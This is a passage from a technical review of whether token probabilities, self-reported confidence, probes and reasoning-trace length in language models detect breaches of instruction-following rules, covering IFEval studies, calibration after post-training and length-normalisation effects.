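Most of this work uses IFEval, a benchmark that Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues released in 2023. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules drawn from 25 types, according to *When Thinking Fails* (2025). A typical prompt gives a task, such as writing a résumé for a software engineer, and a rule about the text. The types listed in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) include using a required keyword, writing only in a given language, staying within a word limit and starting a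 particular paragraph with a particular word. Each type has a function that checks the response and returns pass or fail, for example by searching for a forbidden word or counting the words to check a limit.

The labels still depend on a few choices. *When Thinking Fails* uses a "loose" setting that allows stray formatting marks, whereas Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, pass a response only if it meets every rule in the prompt. Dong and colleagues also corrected some of the original prompts, which they found flawed or ambiguous. A pass-or-fail label treats a near miss like a complete failure. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, avoids this with checkers that also return a graded score, so a 48-word response to a 50-word rule fails but scores about 0.96.

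### Six scores and a probe

Heo and colleagues ran the most complete test so far of whether a model's uncertainty tracks its compliance. They used four chat models: LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. Each model answered the IFEval prompts by greedy decoding, always writing the most probable next token, and the checkers labelled whether each answer complied.

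The model then scored its own responses in six ways. Three scores come from the tokens of the response: perplexity, sequence probability and mean token entropy. Mean token entropy is meant to be low when the model is confident in each token. The other three come from asking the model about the response: P(True), its normalised form, and a stated confidence from 0 to 9.

They later added a linear probe, a simple model that takes the numbers in one of the network's layers and learns from labelled examples to predict whether the response complied. The probe needs labels, so it isn't really an alternative to the other six. It is more useful for checking how much information about compliance the model contains.

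On the original IFEval, every score performed close to chance. The average AUROC over rule types ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the score and the model, and was highest for sequence probability on the larger LLaMA-2. Perplexity averaged 0.43 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. For rules about how a response must start or end, its AUROC fell to 0.33 and 0.30 on the two LLaMA-2 models. Reversing the score would have made it somewhat useful there, but its AUROC on Mistral was 0.48, so nobody could have known in advance to reverse it.

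Greedy decoding may be part of the reason. Each token in these responses, including those that broke the rule, was the one the model gave the highest probability at that step, so breaking the rule doesn't necessarily result in a low probability.

### Three things mixed up with compliance

Heo and colleagues didn't take these results at face value, because they found that IFEval mixes compliance with other properties of a response.

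Response length is one confound. Sequence probability falls with every extra token, so it favours short responses whatever they say. Responses that broke the rule were longer on average for all four models, though the gap varied from 298 tokens against 241 for the smaller LLaMA-2 to 258 against 251 for Mistral. Counting words would therefore have had some of the same success. The relationship also depends on the rule. The smaller LLaMA-2 wrote 49 tokens on average when it obeyed a rule against punctuation and 246 when it broke it, presumably because a short text has fewer places for a comma. With the keyword rules, Mistral's compliant responses were longer than those that broke the rule.

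The quality of the writing also affects the scores, as in the example of the solar system. Writing that GPT-4 rated highly raised the smaller LLaMA-2's stated confidence by 0.5 to 0.8 of a point, while obeying the rule raised it by only 0.1 to 0.4. This is probably partly due to the wording of the question, which called for "an overall score", with higher numbers for "better overall performance", whereas the P(True) question was directly about whether the response followed the rule.

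The models' mistakes also differed in severity. When GPT-4 graded how well responses followed their instructions, passing responses scored 1.1 points higher than failing ones for the larger LLaMA-2, but 0.5 points higher for the smaller one. The smaller model's failures were therefore harder to spot, which made its test harder and the comparison of the two models' AUROCs unfair.

### The controlled versions

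To deal with this, Heo and colleagues built two new sets of responses and had all four models score the same texts. Both sets include only responses that GPT-4 rated above 8 for quality on a scale from 0 to 9.

For the Controlled version, GPT-4 wrote responses that followed the rule, broke it plainly or broke it subtly, with about 400 of each kind. One prompt asks for a refinery operator's résumé that includes the words "friends" and "Hanson". The plain breach contains neither word, and the subtle one contains "Hanson" but not "friends". The responses are roughly matched in length, averaging 216 tokens for compliant ones, 236 for plain breaches and 235 for subtle ones.

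The Realistic version contains responses that five chat models wrote in the ordinary way, with no adjustment for length. Responses that broke a rule averaged 308 tokens, and compliant responses averaged 235.

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models.

| Score | Original IFEval | Controlled, plain breaches | Controlled, subtle breaches | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.43–0.48 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.42–0.52 |
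| Sequence probability | 0.48–0.61 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.44–0.50 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.46–0.51 |
| P(True) | 0.45–0.51 | 0.45–0.56 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.47–0.57 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Stated confidence | 0.50–0.53 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Linear probe | – | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

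When length was roughly balanced, sequence probability lost its advantage and its AUROC fell below 0.5. It recovered in the Realistic version, where length again helped distinguish breaches from compliant responses. The results by rule type only partly fit this explanation. For rules about how to start or end, the Realistic breaches were much longer than the compliant responses (411 tokens against 243), and sequence probability did well, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.76. For punctuation rules, the breaches were more than three times as long, yet the AUROC was only 0.57 or 0.58, though that comparison is based on just 32 responses.

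For plain breaches, asking the model usually worked better than reading the probabilities of the response. Mistral had the best stated confidence (0.71) and Phi-3-mini the best normalised P(True) (0.72), so the larger LLaMA-2 led on neither, though it did lead on perplexity. Without normalising, P(True) fell from 0.72 to 0.56 for Phi-3-mini and from 0.66 to 0.48 for Mistral. Normalising divides by p(A) + p(B), which can change the ranking only if that total varies between responses, so the unnormalised score must partly measure how likely the model is to answer with a letter at all.

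Heo and colleagues call normalised P(True) reliable for plain breaches and for the Realistic version. Their claim about the Realistic version is hard to accept, since scores of 0.51 to 0.56 are barely better than guessing.

No method reliably detected subtle breaches. The score for stated confidence on Mistral fell from 0.71 to 0.56, and the probe, which had been the best method, fell to between 0.51 and 0.58. The highest score was 0.62, for Phi-3-mini's normalised P(True). Given one compliant and one non-compliant response, that method would pick the wrong one 38% of the time.

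Perplexity in particular has trouble detecting broken rules, perhaps because a single token has little effect on it. Suppose a response has 235 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, which gives a perplexity of 1.65. If one token breaks the rule and has a probability of 0.001, the average falls to about −0.53 and the perplexity rises to 1.69. Ordinary differences in wording probably change perplexity more than that. A missing keyword is even harder to detect, because a résumé can leave out "friends" without containing any improbable token, except perhaps the one that ends the text.

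Differences between types of rule were mostly small. Heo and colleagues single out punctuation, where models complied only 11% to 24% of the time on IFEval but stated confidence still separated plain breaches from compliance fairly well. They suggest that models may notice this failure but be unable to avoid it, because nearly all their training text is punctuated. The data don't particularly support this plausible idea, since the AUROC for punctuation was about the same as for the other types. The probe's results varied a lot by type, from 0.33 to 1.00 for language rules in the Realistic version. But those figures mean very little, because there were only twelve such responses and the probe was tested on only 30% of the data.

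### Whether the information is there before the response

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked at the probe more closely in a companion study, *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, using the same four models. IFEval has only about 20 tasks for each type of rule, and the tasks differ between types, so a probe's results could reflect the task rather than the rule. They therefore paired each of five types of rule with the same 100 tasks. The rules were to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a set number of times, include placeholders in square brackets, and end with a given sentence.

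They trained the probe on 70 of the tasks and tested it on the other 30. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 using the model's state after it had read the prompt but before it had written anything. It did about as well using the model's state at the end of the response (0.72 to 0.86), but was close to chance using the state halfway through.

A probe applied before the model writes its first word must be predicting a breach rather than detecting one in the text, and it may be relying on fairly superficial facts about the prompt. Phi-3-mini obeyed the rule about word frequency every time. If the AUROC pools the five types of rule, as it seems to, a probe could gain a good deal just by recognising the type. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) makes a related point about probes that predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will obey. Its best probe scored 0.97, but surface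 features of the input could explain all but 17 points of that, so the probe should be compared with those features rather than with chance.

The test on new types of rule supports this reading. When Heo and colleagues trained the probe on four types of rule and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC before the response fell to between 0.50 and 0.56. Repeating the experiment with all 25 IFEval types gave similar results. The probe had therefore not found a general signal that a response would comply.

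Heo and colleagues also used the probe to steer the models. Before a model wrote its response, they shifted its last-layer representation in the direction that the probe associated with success. Compliance rose from 57% to 59% and from 61% to 65% for the two LLaMA-2 models, from 58% to 64% for Mistral and from 71% to 74% for Phi-3-mini, with no loss of quality. Random shifts lowered compliance. The direction therefore has some causal influence, but the gains are small, and the probe had been trained on the same prompts. The researchers report that holding out 30% of the data gave similar but slightly worse results.

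In a test of what the direction represents, rewording a prompt moved the model's state along it more than making the rule easier or the task more familiar did. The test used 20 prompts with one type of rule, on the two LLaMA-2 models.

### Forbidden words, with and without the rule

None of these experiments tested the likelihood contrast. The closest thing to a test is *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), which studied one very simple rule. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to answer 2,500 questions, such as "The capital of France is ___", in exactly one word. A second version of each prompt also banned the obvious answer, in this case "Paris". Rana computed the probability of the banned word under both prompts, sampled 16 answers to each prompt that contained the ban, and used a string search to find the violations.

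The model used the banned word more often when that word was more probable without the ban. It broke the ban 5% of the time when that probability was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was 0.8 or more. Individual prompts varied widely around this trend.

When the prompt includes the ban, one minus the probability of the banned word is very nearly the model's chance of complying. Token probabilities can therefore measure compliance with some rules, at least on average over the model's possible answers. This works here because compliance depends on a single word in a known place. For "use at most 200 words", the same calculation would require adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of texts.

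The likelihood contrast did less well. In 624 of the 2,500 prompts, the model's most probable answer contained the banned word. The answer was supposed to be a single word, so its contrast is positive whenever the ban makes that word more probable. This happened in 27% of the failures, and a test that treats a positive contrast as compliance would have passed those answers. In another 33% of the failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by no more than 0.1.

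The effect was strongest for words that the model had been unlikely to use. Among the 62 failures of that kind, the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Mentioning Paris in order to forbid it can make the model more likely to say Paris. The contrast then correctly reflects a large effect of the rule, but the effect is the opposite of the one intended. Rana calculated probabilities only for the banned words, so the experiment can't show how often a compliant answer would get a negative contrast. It also covers only one model and one-word answers.

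### Newer models

The models that Heo and colleagues tested are old, and newer ones obey IFEval's rules most of the time. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9%. A score may therefore have few violations left to detect.

They then wrote nine variations of each prompt. Three reworded it, three added a harmless extra rule, and three changed a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". GPT-5 passed all ten versions for 78.4% of the prompts. The small Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop of the 46 models they tested, from 58.0% to 22.2%.

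This measure is strict, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the variations are harder than the originals. A model that passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. The result does show that for about one test case in five, GPT-5 fails at least one close variation of a prompt that it mostly handles. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" turned many passes into failures.

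Prompts with many rules are harder to follow completely. Vasileva tested 15 models on up to twelve rules at once, using 36 types of rule with program checkers. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. With eight rules, responses satisfied 41% of the individual rules on average across the models, but only 5.7% of responses satisfied all eight. Failures on different rules were nearly independent (the average correlation was 0.07), so knowing that a response broke one rule barely helps predict whether it broke another. A single score for the whole response would therefore be of limited use, even if accurate.

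So there are still plenty of breaches to detect, but hardly anyone has tested whether newer models' token probabilities reveal them. The closest test is by Dong and colleagues, who took 1,200 prompts for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, half of which the model had followed, and tried to predict the outcome before the model answered. Perplexity had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53, and stated confidence 0.55 and 0.52. A probe reached 0.76 on both models, but that figure is for each model's best layer, chosen on the same prompts. They used the perplexity of the prompt, which measures how familiar the request is, so they didn't directly test the log-likelihood of a response. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Heo and colleagues' comparison on a model from 2026.

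Studies in which models assess their own work in words have had similar results. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models overestimate how well their code meets the constraints they were given.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, got a more encouraging result without using token probabilities. They ran each of 130 prompts five times on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured how much each model's answers to a prompt disagreed, which they call answer instability. The majority answer was wrong 9.5% of the time when all five answers agreed and 61.6% of the time when they didn't. Instability predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.963 on prompts with a rule to follow, such as listing three colours in a particular data format. The AUROC was 0.68 on mathematics questions and 0.66 on multiple-choice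 questions.

The 0.963 is much less impressive than it looks, because for the prompts with rules, Arana and colleagues used the checker's pass or fail verdict as the "answer" from each response. Instability therefore measured how much the verdicts varied over five attempts, and anyone who can compute that can read the verdicts directly. There were also only 30 of these prompts, and GPT-4o passed all of them.

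Without a checker, one would have to compare the texts themselves, and different texts can follow a rule equally well. For this reason, Heo and colleagues left out methods that compare texts. In their example, one sentence says that exercise strengthens muscles and another says that it reduces stress. Both follow the instruction, but a method that looks for differences in meaning would give a high uncertainty estimate.

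### Rules without a checker

If a program can check a rule, there is little reason to use token probabilities. Dong and colleagues got better results by sampling several responses and keeping one that passed the check. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B outperformed the far larger LLaMA-3.3-70B, the best open model in their comparison. Token probabilities would be valuable for rules that no program can check, but the experiments above didn't test any rules of that kind.

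Checkable rules are mostly about form, and some are strange. For example, one rule in the training set described in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* requires the model to wrap every pair of consecutive words in double angle quotation marks. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a harder successor to IFEval, acknowledges that its rules can seem contrived and that many rules from real users have no easily verifiable answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that tells a model to write a checking program only if the program will be exact, and otherwise to leave the requirement to a human. A rule such as "Be honest" would be left to the human.

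The scores might do better or worse on principles such as honesty. They might do better because models read tokens, not letters or words, so a poor P(True) result on a word limit may only mean that the model is bad at counting. Judging honesty depends more on knowing facts, and Kadavath and colleagues had more success with P(True) on factual questions. The scores might do worse because many breaches of honesty are a matter of emphasis or omission, which is less clear-cut than whether a response contains a comma. Those breaches look more like the subtle ones in the Controlled version, where even a probe trained on labelled examples did little better than guessing. There is also little reason to expect success on rules of form to transfer to honesty when a probe can't transfer from keywords to closing sentences.

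## Calibration studies

Someone who wants a human to review every response with less than an 80% chance of compliance needs a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance. The AUROC figures from IFEval don't show whether it does. Most calibration research concerns factual correctness. A model answers a quiz question or reads a claim, and researchers compare its confidence with the truth.

This evidence is only partly relevant to rules. A model can check whether a response contains a comma from the response alone, but it may never have learned the facts needed to judge a claim about history. Accuracy on facts is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on rules. However, P(True) uses the same "(A)" and "(B)" tokens for compliance as for facts, so anything that distorts their probabilities would probably affect both.

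### Pretrained models and the effect of post-training

In an early study, Kadavath and colleagues found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, as long as the prompt listed the options in a suitable format. P(True) was also well calibrated on open questions, including trivia, arithmetic and programming, and it improved when the prompt showed other answers the model had sampled.

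Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining might have this effect. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative log-probability of the text that actually comes next. If the model puts 70% on its preferred answer across a group of two-option questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.70. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.67. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They then assume that pretraining makes the adjustments that are easy to learn. For an adjustment to be easy to learn, the model must be able to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

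To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Their confidence measure is therefore the share of samples that agree, not the probability of one token. Nearly all the pretrained models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

The theorem covers any way of sorting responses into groups, including "complies" and "does not comply". If human writers exceed a word limit 30% of the time, a calibrated pretrained model would also exceed it 30% of the time. This rate describes the responses the model would write to the prompt, but it doesn't give the probability that one finished response complies, which a reviewer needs.

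Calibration gets worse in post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported an ECE of 0.007 for the pretrained model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 0.074 after post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the one trained only to imitate example responses stayed closer to the pretrained model. Imitation uses the same penalty as pretraining, but a reward for good answers doesn't include that penalty, so a model that is right 60% of the time gets the most reward by always giving its best guess.

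One early fix was to raise the temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, note that post-trained models usually need a temperature above 2.0. At 2.5, probabilities of 0.95 for "(A)" and 0.05 for "(B)" become 0.76 and 0.24. With two options, this never changes which of two responses scores higher, so it can improve ECE but not AUROC. Even without this fix, the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model on four multiple-choice datasets was 0.15 to 0.23 for token probabilities, compared with 0.21 to 0.50 for confidence stated in numbers.

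Later work suggests that temperature scaling cannot always repair the damage. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models. Many post-trained models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on a single answer letter for almost every question. P(True) was also often close to 1, and it showed no meaningful relation to whether the answer was right. Rescaling cannot fix scores that no longer rank right answers above wrong ones. By contrast, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with each other was well calibrated.

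Müller and colleagues also warn that ECE can hide this collapse when all the scores lie near the model's average accuracy. This matters for rules that strong models nearly always follow. On GPT-5's responses to IFEval, a constant score of 0.96 would have an ECE of almost zero but would detect no violations.

A token's probability can also be extreme simply because the model's output is nearly deterministic. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" every time, with a token probability of at least 0.998, even when told the coin was fair. A probability of 0.998 on an answer token therefore need not estimate the likelihood of anything outside the text. The result doesn't show that either model would misstate the odds if asked.

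### The same claim under "true" and "false"

*Truth in Contrast* (October 2026) scores a claim using the likelihood of its tokens instead of asking the model for a verdict. Srey and colleagues put the words "The following statement is factually true:" before a claim and compute the log-likelihood of the claim's tokens. They repeat this with "factually false" and subtract the second log-likelihood from the first. They divide the difference by the number of tokens, average it over five wordings of the two introductions, and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function σ, which DPO applies to differences in reward.

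As with rules, subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes much of the effect of unusual wording. If a rare name such as Ouagadougou lowers the log-likelihood by 4 under both introductions, the difference stays the same.

To make this precise, let ε₁ be the error in the log-likelihood under "true", meaning the model's value minus the value it would have if the model knew exactly how true claims are distributed. Let ε₀ be the corresponding error under "false". The error in the log-odds of truth is then ε₁ − ε₀, plus any error in the assumed share of true claims. Suppose that share is correct and that the two errors have the same mean, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ. Srey and colleagues prove that

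calibration error ≤ (s / 2√2) · √(1 − ρ)

Calibration error here means the root-mean-square gap between the score and the actual rate of truth, rather than expected calibration error (ECE). The bound follows because the variance of ε₁ − ε₀ is 2s²(1 − ρ), and an error of one unit in the log-odds changes a probability by at most 0.25. When s is 2, the bound is 0.71 if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.22 if their correlation is 0.9, and 0.07 if it is 0.99.

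Srey and colleagues treat the size of the correlation as an open empirical question. The proof also requires finite errors, which rules out claims that are simply true or false, because a true claim has zero probability among false claims and its log-likelihood there is minus infinity. The bound is a reason to expect subtraction to help, but it guarantees little about the tests that follow.

Those tests used twelve models of up to 14 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and a post-trained version, and 48,680 statements in eight languages. The table gives averages over all eight languages and separate figures for English and Hindi.

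| Score | AUROC, mean | ECE, mean | AUROC, English | ECE, English | AUROC, Hindi | ECE, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| P(True) | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

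The contrast ranks claims about as well as normalised P(True) and has a much lower ECE. But sequence probability, which barely distinguishes true claims from false ones, has a lower ECE than the contrast in six of the eight languages. The contrast has the lowest average ECE mainly because of Hindi and Thai, where its ranking is weak.

This is probably because the contrast is rarely far from 0.5. A total difference of 2.4 would correspond to a probability of 0.92, but dividing it by the length of an eight-token claim gives 0.3, which corresponds to 0.57. When about half the claims are true, scores near 0.5 are well calibrated even if they barely distinguish true claims from false ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The contrast averaged 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every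 time. None of the other nine scores tested beat that constant answer on average.

The same compression would worsen calibration wherever compliance is very common or very rare. When Srey and colleagues changed the share of false claims to as little as 10% or as much as 90%, the ECE of the contrast rose from about 0.1 to 0.4, the same as always predicting 0.5. Supplying the correct share brought the ECE down to as low as 0.04. Compliance rates vary so much across rules and models that anyone using the contrast as a probability of compliance would need to estimate the rate separately for each rule and model.

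Post-training again made both measures less informative. In pretrained models with a plain prompt, normalised P(True) had an AUROC of 0.78 and the contrast had 0.74. In post-trained models with the usual chat formatting, these fell to 0.55 and 0.65. The contrast's calibration improved, however, with its ECE falling from 0.14 to 0.09.

One could build a similar contrast for a rule, with introductions such as "The following reply is one word long:" and "The following reply is several words long:". This contrast might cancel the effect of rare names in the same way, but it would probably still favour the reply about the Moon that opens with "One word:".

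### Calibrated scores that contradict each other

A score can have an ECE of zero and still be incoherent. A response with at most 50 words also has at most 100, so the probability that it meets the 50-word limit can't exceed the probability that it meets the 100-word limit. In this made-up example, a score rates 100 emails and 100 reports against both limits.

| Responses | Rule | Score | Number that comply |
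|---|---|---|---|
| 100 emails | at most 50 words | 0.8 | 65 |
| 100 emails | at most 100 words | 0.6 | 65 |
| 100 reports | at most 50 words | 0.6 | 55 |
| 100 reports | at most 100 words | 0.8 | 95 |

Of the 200 cases scored 0.8, 160 comply, and of the 200 scored 0.6, 120 comply. The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet they give every email a higher chance of meeting the stricter limit than the looser one. This can happen because calibration depends only on averages over cases with the same score, so it does not constrain how two scores for the same response relate to each other.

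In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) looked for contradictions like this in factual questions that take two steps. To say where the author of *Frankenstein* was born, for example, a model has to identify Mary Shelley and then recall her birthplace. Asking where Mary Shelley was born removes the first step, so confidence should not fall. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking's confidence fell on 31% of questions. On smaller samples, the rate for five other models ranged from 14% to 40%.

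The 31% comes from measuring confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, not from token probabilities. When the model reported its own confidence instead, the rate was only 4.9%, but nearly all of those scores were at the extremes, and two scores close to 1 leave little room for a contradiction. P(True) did badly on a different test, in which Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 quiz questions and added up the normalised P(True) of the distinct answers. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be 1, but on average it was off by 4.1. The model must often have rated several incompatible answers as almost certainly correct.

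The 31% probably overstates how incoherent the model is. Suppose it wrongly attributes *Frankenstein* to Percy Shelley and can give his birthplace but not Mary's. It would then be more confident about the two-step question than about Mary's birthplace, and its probabilities would be consistent despite the error. Sampling only 16 answers also adds noise, which can reverse the order of two similar confidences.

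Rules about form would allow a cleaner test, because the logical relations between them do not depend on the model's knowledge of the world. A response that meets a 50-word limit also meets a 100-word limit, so its probability of meeting the 100-word limit should be at least as high. A response either contains a comma or does not, so the probabilities of those two verdicts should add up to 1. These checks require no labels. A score that failed either check could not be a coherent probability of compliance, though a score that passed both could still be inaccurate.

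### What hidden reasoning does to the probabilities

Many recent models write out a long piece of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and some services hide it from the user. This changes what the probability of the answer means. If z is a trace, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a sum over every trace the model might have written, as *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets out:

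p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

A single run shows only p(y|x, z) for the one trace the model wrote. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction between uncertainty about a question before any reasoning and uncertainty about the answer given one line of reasoning.

Suppose a model counts the words in a response in its reasoning trace, then answers whether the response has at most 50. In 70% of traces it counts 48 and assigns "yes" a probability of 0.99. In the other 30% it counts 53 and assigns "yes" a probability of 0.02. Its overall probability of answering "yes" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70, but someone who runs it once sees either 0.99 or 0.02. The 0.99 is reasonable given a count of 48, but it measures only how firmly the answer follows from the trace, not the risk that the count is wrong.

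Running the model repeatedly and counting the answers gives an estimate of the 0.70, but 16 runs leave a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The full sum is not automatically calibrated either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the samples gave it. Their theory predicts poor calibration in this case because a model that needs to reason can't work out its answer before it starts.

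Scores computed from a response's own tokens should also be less reliable. If the trace contains a draft, the final response will be highly probable whether or not the draft obeyed the rule. The likelihood contrast would shrink towards zero if the trace reveals the rule, for example by saying "the user wants one word", because deleting the rule from the prompt would leave it in the trace. Deleting the trace as well would mean scoring the response under conditions quite unlike those in which the model wrote it.

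Reasoning traces settle the answer more fully in some models than in others. Müller and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer letter after the reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early and ended with nearly all the probability on it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their traces, and their probabilities stayed spread out. Their calibration was about as good as that of the pretrained models, or better. Differences in training are the most plausible cause, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

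*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured confidence at each step of reasoning. Standard confidence scores computed from token log-probabilities were above 0.8 whether or not the final answer was right, and their rank correlation with correctness was only 0.17 at the first step. Calibration got worse as the reasoning went on. The study compared the confidence at every step with the correctness of the final answer, which is a questionable standard for the early steps.

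### Trace length and stated confidence

Because token probabilities are this unreliable, researchers have looked for other signals in reasoning models. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found that shorter traces tend to lead to correct answers. They tested six reasoning models on ten datasets and compared trace length with the confidence that the models stated in words or numbers. The two signals' average AUROCs were within two or three points of each other. Neither signal was much use before reasoning training.

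Devic and colleagues put the two signals on a common scale and added them. For the four larger models, the sum did best in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The two signals are only loosely correlated, so each adds information the other lacks.

Long traces contain more words such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread and the reasoning could go in different directions. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting the 50 tokens with the widest spread gave an average AUROC of 0.74, against 0.73 for trace length. Sequence probability also reached 0.74, far above its results on IFEval or on true and false claims, but it may mostly reflect trace length.

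Devic and colleagues considered two more mundane explanations for why trace length predicts correctness. One is that harder questions need longer traces, but length still predicted correctness among questions of similar difficulty. The other is that the link comes from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length and so penalizes long wrong answers less. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that drops the division, and the AUROC of trace length rose from 0.56 to 0.59 with both. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.56 with GRPO and to 0.57 with the variant, so reasoning training doesn't always improve it. All the models in the study derive from Qwen2.5, and both signals weakened on questions that the models mostly got wrong.

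Stated confidence has its own calibration problems. In Müller and colleagues' tests, post-trained models kept repeating a few high numbers that were unrelated to accuracy, and reasoning models did only slightly better. The confidence behind hedging phrases such as "I think" can also vary between sets of questions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured this confidence in 13 models by how consistently their sampled responses supported the sentences containing such phrases. For GPT-5, a phrase's typical confidence on one set of questions was off by an average of 0.11 for new questions from the same set and 0.26 for questions from a different set. A threshold fitted to quiz questions might therefore not work for questions about compliance.

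Trace length is not a probability, so converting 3,000 tokens into an 80% chance of compliance would require labelled examples. Each kind of prompt would probably need its own examples, because a request with ten rules is likely to take more reasoning than a request with one, even when the model obeys them all.

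## Experiments on length, word frequency and phrasing

A good measure of compliance would give the same score to two responses that follow a rule equally well, even if they differ in length, vocabulary and phrasing. Most of the evidence on whether token probabilities do this comes from related problems, such as multiple-choice questions, preference training and grammar, so it applies only indirectly to written rules.

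### What dividing by length repairs and distorts

Every token adds a log-probability that is at most zero, so a sequence's log-likelihood cannot rise as a response gets longer. In this invented example, ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.8, filler tokens (such as those in a stock sign-off) have 0.98, and a token that breaks the rule has 0.001.

| Response | Tokens | Complies? | Sum of log-probabilities | Average per token |
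|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 10 | yes | −2.23 | −0.22 |
| Long answer | 100 | yes | −22.31 | −0.22 |
| Short answer plus filler | 100 | yes | −4.05 | −0.04 |
| Short answer with a breach | 10 | no | −8.92 | −0.89 |
| Short answer with a breach, plus filler | 100 | no | −10.73 | −0.11 |

The short and long answers both comply, and the model assigns the same probability to each token, but the long answer is about 500 million times less probable because it has more tokens. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes this difference and gives both answers −0.22. The length effect helped sequence probability on IFEval because the answers that broke the rules tended to be longer, which lowered their probability.

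But adding filler can raise the average without making the answer any more compliant. Ninety tokens of filler raise the compliant answer's average from −0.22 to −0.04. Filler also raises the average of the answer that breaks the rule from −0.89 to −0.11, which is higher than the compliant answer's average without filler. Perplexity depends only on this average, so it has the same weakness.

Averaging helps on some tasks but not others. Goel compared three ways of choosing among listed answers: the highest probability, the highest average log-probability, and the ratio that discounts answers likely after any question. The tests were TruthfulQA, COPA (which asks for causes and effects) and StoryCloze (which asks for the right ending to a story). The figures are the share of questions answered correctly.

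| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | COPA | StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Probability | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 XL | Average | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2 XL | Ratio | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
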